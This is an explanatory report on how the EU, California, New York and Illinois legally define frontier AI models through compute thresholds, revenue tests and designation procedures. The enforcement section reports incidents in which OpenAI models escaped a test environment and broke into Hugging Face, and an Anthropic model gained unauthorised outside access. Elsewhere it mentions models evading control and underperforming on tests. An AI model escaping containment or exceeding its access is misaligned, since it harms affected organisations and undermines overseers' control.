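# How Countries Define Frontier AI Models in Law, and Whether the Definitions Can Be Reconciled

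## How a law decides which AI models count as frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Such models write software, answer questions in almost any field and operate other programs for users. Since 2023, several governments have placed duties on the companies that build them, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. These laws must define which models they cover so that companies know whether the duties apply to them, but the definitions are quite different. The European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois start from the amount of computation used to develop a model. The United Kingdom and the US federal government rely more on descriptions and government testing, and China's rules depend on whether a company offers a service to the public.

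"Frontier model" is hard to define in law because the models at the frontier keep changing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which grew out of a request from California's governor, listed eight frontier models as of March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Fourteen months later, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven, none of which were on the earlier list. A statute that listed models by name would be out of date almost at once, so lawmakers need a test that can classify models that haven't been built yet.

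### Models, systems, services and developers

The law distinguishes AI models from the systems and services built on them, a distinction that everyday speech blurs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between "model" and "system" unclear in many of them. It proposes defining a model as its parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and its architecture (the way those numbers fit together), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A service is a system that a company makes available to users. ChatGPT in early 2023 was a service, and GPT-3.5 was the model behind it. OpenAI developed that model, but many firms run systems and services on models that somebody else trained.

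It matters whether a rule addresses a model or the system or service built on it. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, objecting to how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5. The service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures. As Sun and colleagues point out, the remedy applied to the service, but the data may already have been embedded in the model. In the AlienChat case, a Chinese court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to the system they had built, not to the underlying model.

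The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the rules on systems depend on what people use the system for, while the rules on models apply whatever the eventual use. The model rules bind the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, whether paid or free. They apply wherever the provider has its offices. Sexton observes that rules written only for models will not cover systems such as OpenAI Codex, which connects a model to tools so that it can operate a computer.

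### Training compute

The most common legal test is based on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A FLOP is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its parameters, and nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications.

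Training compute is a total number of operations, like the distance a car has covered, not a speed. Journalists have often confused the two: Fortune (2023) and KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* both gave the legal figures in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how to convert speed into a total. An NVIDIA A100, a chip used by many AI laboratories, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 A100s running for a week to reach the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 530,000 to reach the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. Real training runs need more chips to reach these totals in a week, since chips seldom work at full speed.

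Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of the same amounts of compute in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed that the newer H100 chip would run at 40 percent of its top speed, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, which cost $6.9 million at $2 an hour. He added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs, giving totals of roughly $10 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26 at early 2024 prices.

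Lawmakers chose compute as a stand-in for capability because researchers had found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data. Better prediction tends to go with greater ability on practical tasks. Unlike most other measures, compute can also be calculated in advance, from the design of the model and the amount of data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run begins whether a model will cross a given threshold. This advance notice matters because a government can hardly regulate how a company trains a model if the company learns only after release that the rules applied.

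Compute is also hard to fake. A company could train its model to do worse on a particular test, but Heim and Koessler argue that if it cuts compute without changing its methods, it gets a weaker model, which is less of a worry anyway. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can check the totals without seeing how the model works. But compute doesn't measure danger, and Heim and Koessler, who favour using it, want it only as a first filter, followed by closer examination.

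### What else a definition can test

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, sets out the options. It groups training compute with other technical inputs, namely the number of parameters and the size or type of the training data. Inputs are objective and known early, so a rule based on them is easy to enforce and obey. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, and a fixed threshold then misses models that it should cover. American export controls in the 1990s had the opposite problem of covering too much. They defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second, but commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became useless.

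A law could also use a financial test, based on either the cost of training the model or the size of the company behind it. Such a test spares small firms and universities duties they could not afford, but neither measure tracks danger very closely. Bommasani and colleagues caution against the usual measures of company size, since a small firm can build a highly influential model, as DeepSeek did, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Training costs also fall over time. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models above 10^26 FLOP only if they had also cost more than $100 million to train. On Clark's figures, a training run of that size cost about $100 million when he wrote. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the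 same run would have cost about $52 million by the spring of 2026, and the bill would no longer have covered the model.

Testing a model's capabilities directly avoids the need for a proxy, and such tests keep their meaning as training methods improve. But benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use, give only a rough picture of a general-purpose model, and nobody can run them until the model exists. Governments are trying this approach anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes how Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, calls for classified benchmarking of cyber capabilities to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Some researchers would go further and define the category by risk. This would exclude capable but harmless models, but risk is even harder to measure.

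The same order, as published in the Federal Register, also uses another kind of test, in which the director of the National Security Agency decides in consultation with other officials. An agency can draw on specialists and can revise a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But it lacks a legislature's democratic standing, and in the United States its definitions are easier to challenge in court. Until 2024, American judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute; the Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Institute for Law & AI therefore advises Congress to say explicitly that an agency may write and update the definition. Even then, the ordinary procedure for changing a federal rule takes several months to several years.

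A law can also define frontier models by how many users they have and whether they are offered to the general public or only to a government department. Many harms grow with the number of people exposed, so this test covers risks that a test based on inputs misses. Used alone, however, it is a weak measure of how dangerous a model is, and the number of users is known only after release.

Most definitions combine several of these tests, and joining them with "or" covers more models than joining them with "and". The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered a model that was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test was meant to cover efficient future models that needed less compute. The final text dropped that test and required both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs, which narrowed the law.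 The EU's compute threshold works as one side of an "or", because a model above it is presumed to be covered but a model below it can still be brought under the rules.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Both thresholds date from the last months of 2023. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and its text (Federal Register, 2023) contains two definitions. The first describes a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. No developer could apply that description with certainty, so the order told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions and supplied a second, provisional definition to use until it did. Under this definition, any company training a model with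 more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its plans, its protection of the model's parameters and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

The 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time. The Institute for Law & AI puts the largest at 5 × 10^25 or less, and explains the choice as an attempt to cover models that would go into unfamiliar territory. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, defended the same threshold by saying that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, KSL reported. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but Sexton notes that California and New York have since put the threshold into their own statutes.

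The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times lower. Negotiators reached the political deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Erben and colleagues think the drafters likely chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the day. Fortune reported that experts said only OpenAI's GPT-4 would qualify automatically. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker complained that the threshold was too high because it would cover only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others (Hacker 2023). A few months later, Clark correctly predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. By June 2025, at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP and only a handful had passed 10^26, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Sexton cites.

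The two thresholds differ because the European drafters wanted to cover the best models that already existed, while the American drafters wanted to cover the next generation. Neither threshold marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous. Heim and Koessler acknowledge high uncertainty about how much risk goes with a given amount of compute, so neither side has much scientific basis for insisting on its own figure.

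### Three ways to live with different rules

A company that sells one model in many countries has to check it against every definition, and Bommasani and colleagues call harmonization across jurisdictions critical to reducing that burden. Harmonization is easy to confuse with mutual recognition and equivalence. Suppose a firm makes bicycle helmets in one country and wants to sell them in another. If the two countries harmonize, they write the same crash test into their laws, or tests so close that one helmet design satisfies both. With mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's test reports or approvals, so the firm doesn't have to test the helmet twice. With equivalence, one country studies the other's crash test, finds that it protects heads just as well by a different method, and accepts helmets that pass it. It can do this without asking for anything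 in return, and it can change its mind if the foreign rule changes.

Governments may not agree on which frontier models need an assessment. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold but below the Californian one, so European law may require an assessment where California's frontier rules require none. The EU would then have no Californian documents to accept in place of its own assessment.

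## The European Union: a compute presumption that can be rebutted or overridden

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold, so the AI Act presumes that it is one of the most capable models. Its provider can rebut this presumption by showing otherwise. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate individual models below the threshold. The Act classifies models covered by either route as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

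The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are the main aid to reading the Act. Companies don't have to follow them, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### What makes a model general-purpose

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different products. The article sets no numerical threshold, and the Commission thought it impossible to list every task such a model must be able to perform. The indicative criterion in the Commission's guidelines is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate text or speech, or images or video from a written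 prompt.

The 10^23 FLOP figure is based on recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of very roughly that size and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed 10^22 in an earlier working paper, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure because the models below 10^23 in its first set of examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered such models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

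The guidelines allow exceptions to the criterion in both directions, because whether a model is general-purpose depends on what it can do. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets the criterion, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe. The same is true of a model that only generates songs from lyrics. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is good at many different things. The compute figure mainly helps a company decide when to check what its model can do.

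### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Providers of most general-purpose models have only documentation and copyright duties. Heavier duties apply when a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under the Act, the Commission is to measure these capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools, which it will specify in delegated acts (rules it issues under a power granted in the law itself). Until then, the main working test is the presumption in Article 51(2), which is based on cumulative training compute.

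The definition depends on the level of the "most advanced" models, which the Commission expects to rise over time and doesn't tie to any particular set of abilities. The compute threshold, however, is a fixed number. A company may therefore train a model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, find that it is well behind the leaders, and still face the presumption that the model matches them. To address this problem, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

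The European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, consolidated at 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. It shows no amendment from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended other parts of the AI Act. No delegated act had changed the figure by that date either.

### Notification and rebuttal

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will. Under the guidelines, the provider should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, because it reserves its chips before then, and should notify the Commission at that point if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute during and after training. The notification states the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and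 explains how the provider arrived at it.

A provider that disagrees with the presumption may send its arguments along with the notification. It must show that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The most direct way is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If the model doesn't exist yet, the provider can use scaling laws to forecast its benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will use.

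The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the presumption is easier to rebut for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 8 × 10^25. It does not accept safeguards as grounds for rebuttal. If a provider trains a highly capable model to refuse questions about biological weapons, the Commission still regards it as a model with systemic risk, and the refusals count only towards the provider's duty to reduce that risk.

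The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and sending arguments to the Commission doesn't suspend them. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first show the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. Even then, the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

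### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. It appointed the panel, which has 60 independent experts, in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In either case it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

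- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, training time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences
- benchmark results, the ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, and access to tools
- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

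The annex sets a numerical threshold for only one of these criteria. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market through its reach once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The annex gives no figure for end-users, so there is no threshold against which to measure a chatbot's 50 million private users.

Even the presumption about business users doesn't decide the classification. Suppose a company trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model has 12,000 business users in the EU. Annex XIII presumes a large reach, but the Commission must still judge whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The annex gives no weights for combining the criteria, so the company can't work out in advance how its model will be classified.

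The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the threshold, and the provider risks a fine. When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, such as newer models having overtaken the provider's own. Article 52 allows these requests only for models designated under the annex. A provider whose model falls under the 10^25 presumption makes its case at notification, and the article contains no procedure for lifting the classification later because the model has aged.

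### What counts as training compute

The classification depends on a compute total that providers could calculate in many ways. The Commission generally wants them to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training after the main run). The count also includes some of the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model.

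| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the company merges into this one | Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation |
| | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |
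| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |

If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. Counting such additional computation can take a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For example, a company that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating private data and 0.8 × 10^24 on fine-tuning reaches a total of 1.03 × 10^25, although the main run alone was below the threshold.

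A company can calculate training compute from the number, speed and running time of its chips, as Heim and Koessler did for the A100, or from the model's design. For many large language models, training compute is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text the model trains on. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens.

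A distilled model, which is a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one, can be more capable than its own compute suggests. The developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model. This is less of a problem when both models come from the same company, because the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle and may regard a distilled version as the same model. When another company does the distilling, the Commission may have to use its power to designate the model.

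### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies train a finished model further on their own data. The Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

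Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a bank fine-tunes it with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $6 million on Clark's early 2024 figures. The bank doesn't become a provider, because its fine-tuning uses less than 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute.

The result changes if the developer keeps its compute secret and the bank cannot estimate it. The guidelines then set the cutoff at a third of the legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The same work now puts the bank above the cutoff and makes it a provider.

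If the bank does become a provider, its ordinary documentation duties cover only the modification. But the Commission presumes that a modified version of a systemic-risk model also has high-impact capabilities, so the bank would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risk.

The Commission made the criterion relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. This has a drawback for very large models. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, another company could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it and still be under a third, even though that is nine times the amount that creates the presumption for a new model. The Commission could still find the changes significant, since the criterion is only indicative. It acknowledges that few modifications reach a third at present and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

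### Placing a model on the EU market

Since the provider's location doesn't matter, the reach of the rules depends on what counts as placing a model on the EU market. A provider does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity. Offering the model through a download, a website chatbot, a phone app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model, is enough. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

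The rule also covers indirect sales. If an American developer licenses its model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain, the Commission treats the American developer as the provider of the model. But if the developer had clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the Canadian company becomes the provider.

The Act is much less clear about models that developers use only inside the company. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds a similar exclusion in Article 2(8). A legal commentary, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), argues that the definitions of "model", "provider" and "placing on the market" together leave unreleased models outside the Act, however dangerous they are.

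There are good arguments against reading the Act so narrowly. The Commission treats a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the company needs the model for a product or service it provides to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. A recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the Commission explained in its earlier questions and answers that the exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house.

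A model that handles customer requests from Europe is therefore covered even if no customer can use it directly, while a prototype in a closed test probably isn't. Cases between these two are harder to classify, such as an unreleased model that a company's researchers use to help build the next one. The timing of notification adds to the confusion, because a provider that plans a release may have to notify the Commission before training starts, when the definition, read literally, still excludes the model. A developer that plans no release could argue that it has nothing to notify.

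### Enforcement since August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The incidents made internal use a practical question just as the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August.

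Since that date the AI Office, the European Commission department in charge of these rules, has been able to demand information, examine a model, require changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers only when these aren't enough.

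Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions. Huxiu reported more than 30 recipients but noted that the Commission hadn't published the full list. In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

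In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Lawyers cited there think the research exclusion puts testing beyond the Act's reach, an argument that does not depend on the compute threshold.

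The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings could open that month, though the decision might be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. If the cases reach the Court of Justice, the judges may have to decide how far the Act covers a model before its release. Until then, developers have only the Commission's non-binding view to guide them.

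### Companies' figures and the Commission's discretion

The procedure relies on developers to report themselves. A provider may choose any method of estimating its compute, as long as, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP has no reason to notify, though the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 within that margin. Heim and Koessler noted that cloud companies could check such totals, but Article 52 doesn't provide for such checks.

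Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel answers, but only if it first suspects that something is wrong. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

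Outsiders also have little basis for predicting what the Commission will decide. It must publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. But Article 52 doesn't require it to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting a rebuttal, so companies may learn nothing from another company's successful rebuttal. When journalists asked in September which versions of the models were available in the EU, the Commission wouldn't say, according to Cornelißen, although the Act's application depends on that information.

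Some of this discretion is useful because it lets the Commission designate a small distilled model as posing systemic risk if it performs as well as leading models. The discretion also means that nobody outside the Commission can classify such a model with confidence. A foreign regulator that knows a model's training compute can tell whether the EU presumes systemic risk, but below 10^25 FLOP it must wait for the Commission to decide.

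## California, New York and Illinois: a compute line combined with a revenue test

In California, New York and Illinois, a model is a frontier model if it is general-purpose and took more than 10^26 operations to train. No authority can designate other models as frontier models or exempt one that is above the threshold. A second test, based on the developer's revenue, determines how many duties the developer has. California's law has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and copy California's definitions almost word for word.

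### California's definitions

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The text contains four definitions, each building on the one before.

California defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that learned from broad data, that its developer designed to produce general output, and that people can adapt to many different tasks. This is close to the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, but the EU's depends only on what the model can competently do, while California's also depends on what the developer designed it for. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside both definitions.

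A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because the law counts both kinds, a developer can't get under the threshold by switching from floating-point numbers to integers. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training guided by scores for the model's attempts at tasks) or other material modification. For example, a foundation model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

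The statute leaves open some questions about how to count computation. It doesn't mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission counts if the data are private. It also sets no margin of error for estimates.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Only compute that the company itself uses or intends to use counts. Suppose a bank takes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24. The modified model is above the threshold, but the bank isn't a frontier developer, because the compute it used is far below the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency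 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to New York's version, likewise excludes companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models.

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a frontier developer with no sales of its own counts as large if a retailer with $10 billion in revenue controls it. An independent laboratory with $400 million in revenue does not, even if it has trained one of the most capable models in the world.

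SB 53 also defines "catastrophic risk", but this definition plays no part in deciding which models are covered. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
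- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident requirement excludes some large harms. If criminals used a model for 10,000 unconnected frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

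The definition determines which dangers developers must assess and report. A model above 10^26 operations is still a frontier model even if its developer shows that it presents no catastrophic risk. In the EU, by contrast, a provider can avoid the heavier duties by showing that its model doesn't present systemic risk.

### Which duties depend on revenue

Every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but only large frontier developers need a safety framework. Summaries of the law often obscure this difference. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote that developers with over $500 million in revenue must create safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The statute divides the main duties as follows.

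| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new or substantially modified model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
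| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Make no such statements about following the framework |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports |
| | Send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |

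SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the state can't fine it under this provision. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents can sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them, whatever its size, and a court can order the company to stop and to pay their legal fees.

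The basic report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. The other duties don't depend on a release. A large frontier developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, and incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. California's law therefore clearly covers a powerful model that never leaves the company, while lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act does.

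### From the cost of a model to the size of a company

The financial tests are meant to spare small firms, and the legislature's findings in SB 53 mention the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In two years, the test changed from the cost of the model to the revenue of the company.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied its money test to the model and imposed no duties for one that cost $100 million or less to train. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes, Newsom objected that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous.

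SB 53 doesn't really answer that objection, since it too leaves out every model below 10^26 operations. Newsom accepted a lighter set of duties. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut a model down completely and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. The legislature partly conceded Newsom's point by acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

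An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue test at $100 million. In September 2025, the legislature raised it to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. By then it had also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's analysis describes these changes as a response to opponents' concerns. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and three other business associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

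Raising the revenue threshold weakened SB 53 less than it might have, because frontier developers below the threshold still have the basic duties. Under SB 1047, a model that failed the financial test was not covered at all. The amendments that separated large frontier developers from smaller ones also gave the smaller ones a much shorter report to write.

A revenue test covers more companies as AI companies grow, whereas a fixed cost test covers fewer models of a given size as computing gets cheaper. SB 53 doesn't adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation, so the threshold also falls slightly in real terms each year. Outsiders can check revenue more easily than training costs, at least for listed companies, which publish their revenue, while most developers keep their training costs secret.

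The drawback of the revenue test, as Bommasani and colleagues had warned, is that a small firm can build an influential model. Under SB 53, a small firm that trained a model on its own with more than 10^26 operations would have to report an incident in which the model injured somebody, but it wouldn't have to publish a plan for preventing one.

### New York drops its cost test

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began with a different definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

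To distil a large model, a developer gives it many questions or tasks, collects its outputs, and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. A law that counts only the smaller model's own training compute can fail to cover it, even when it performs nearly as well as a covered model.

New York's $5 million rule was meant to close that gap. At Clark's early 2024 prices, and without his allowance for failed runs, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the main threshold. The rule would have covered some quite small models, provided they were distilled from a frontier model.

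Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature. New York makes such changes through a "chapter amendment", a second law that revises one the governor has just signed. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

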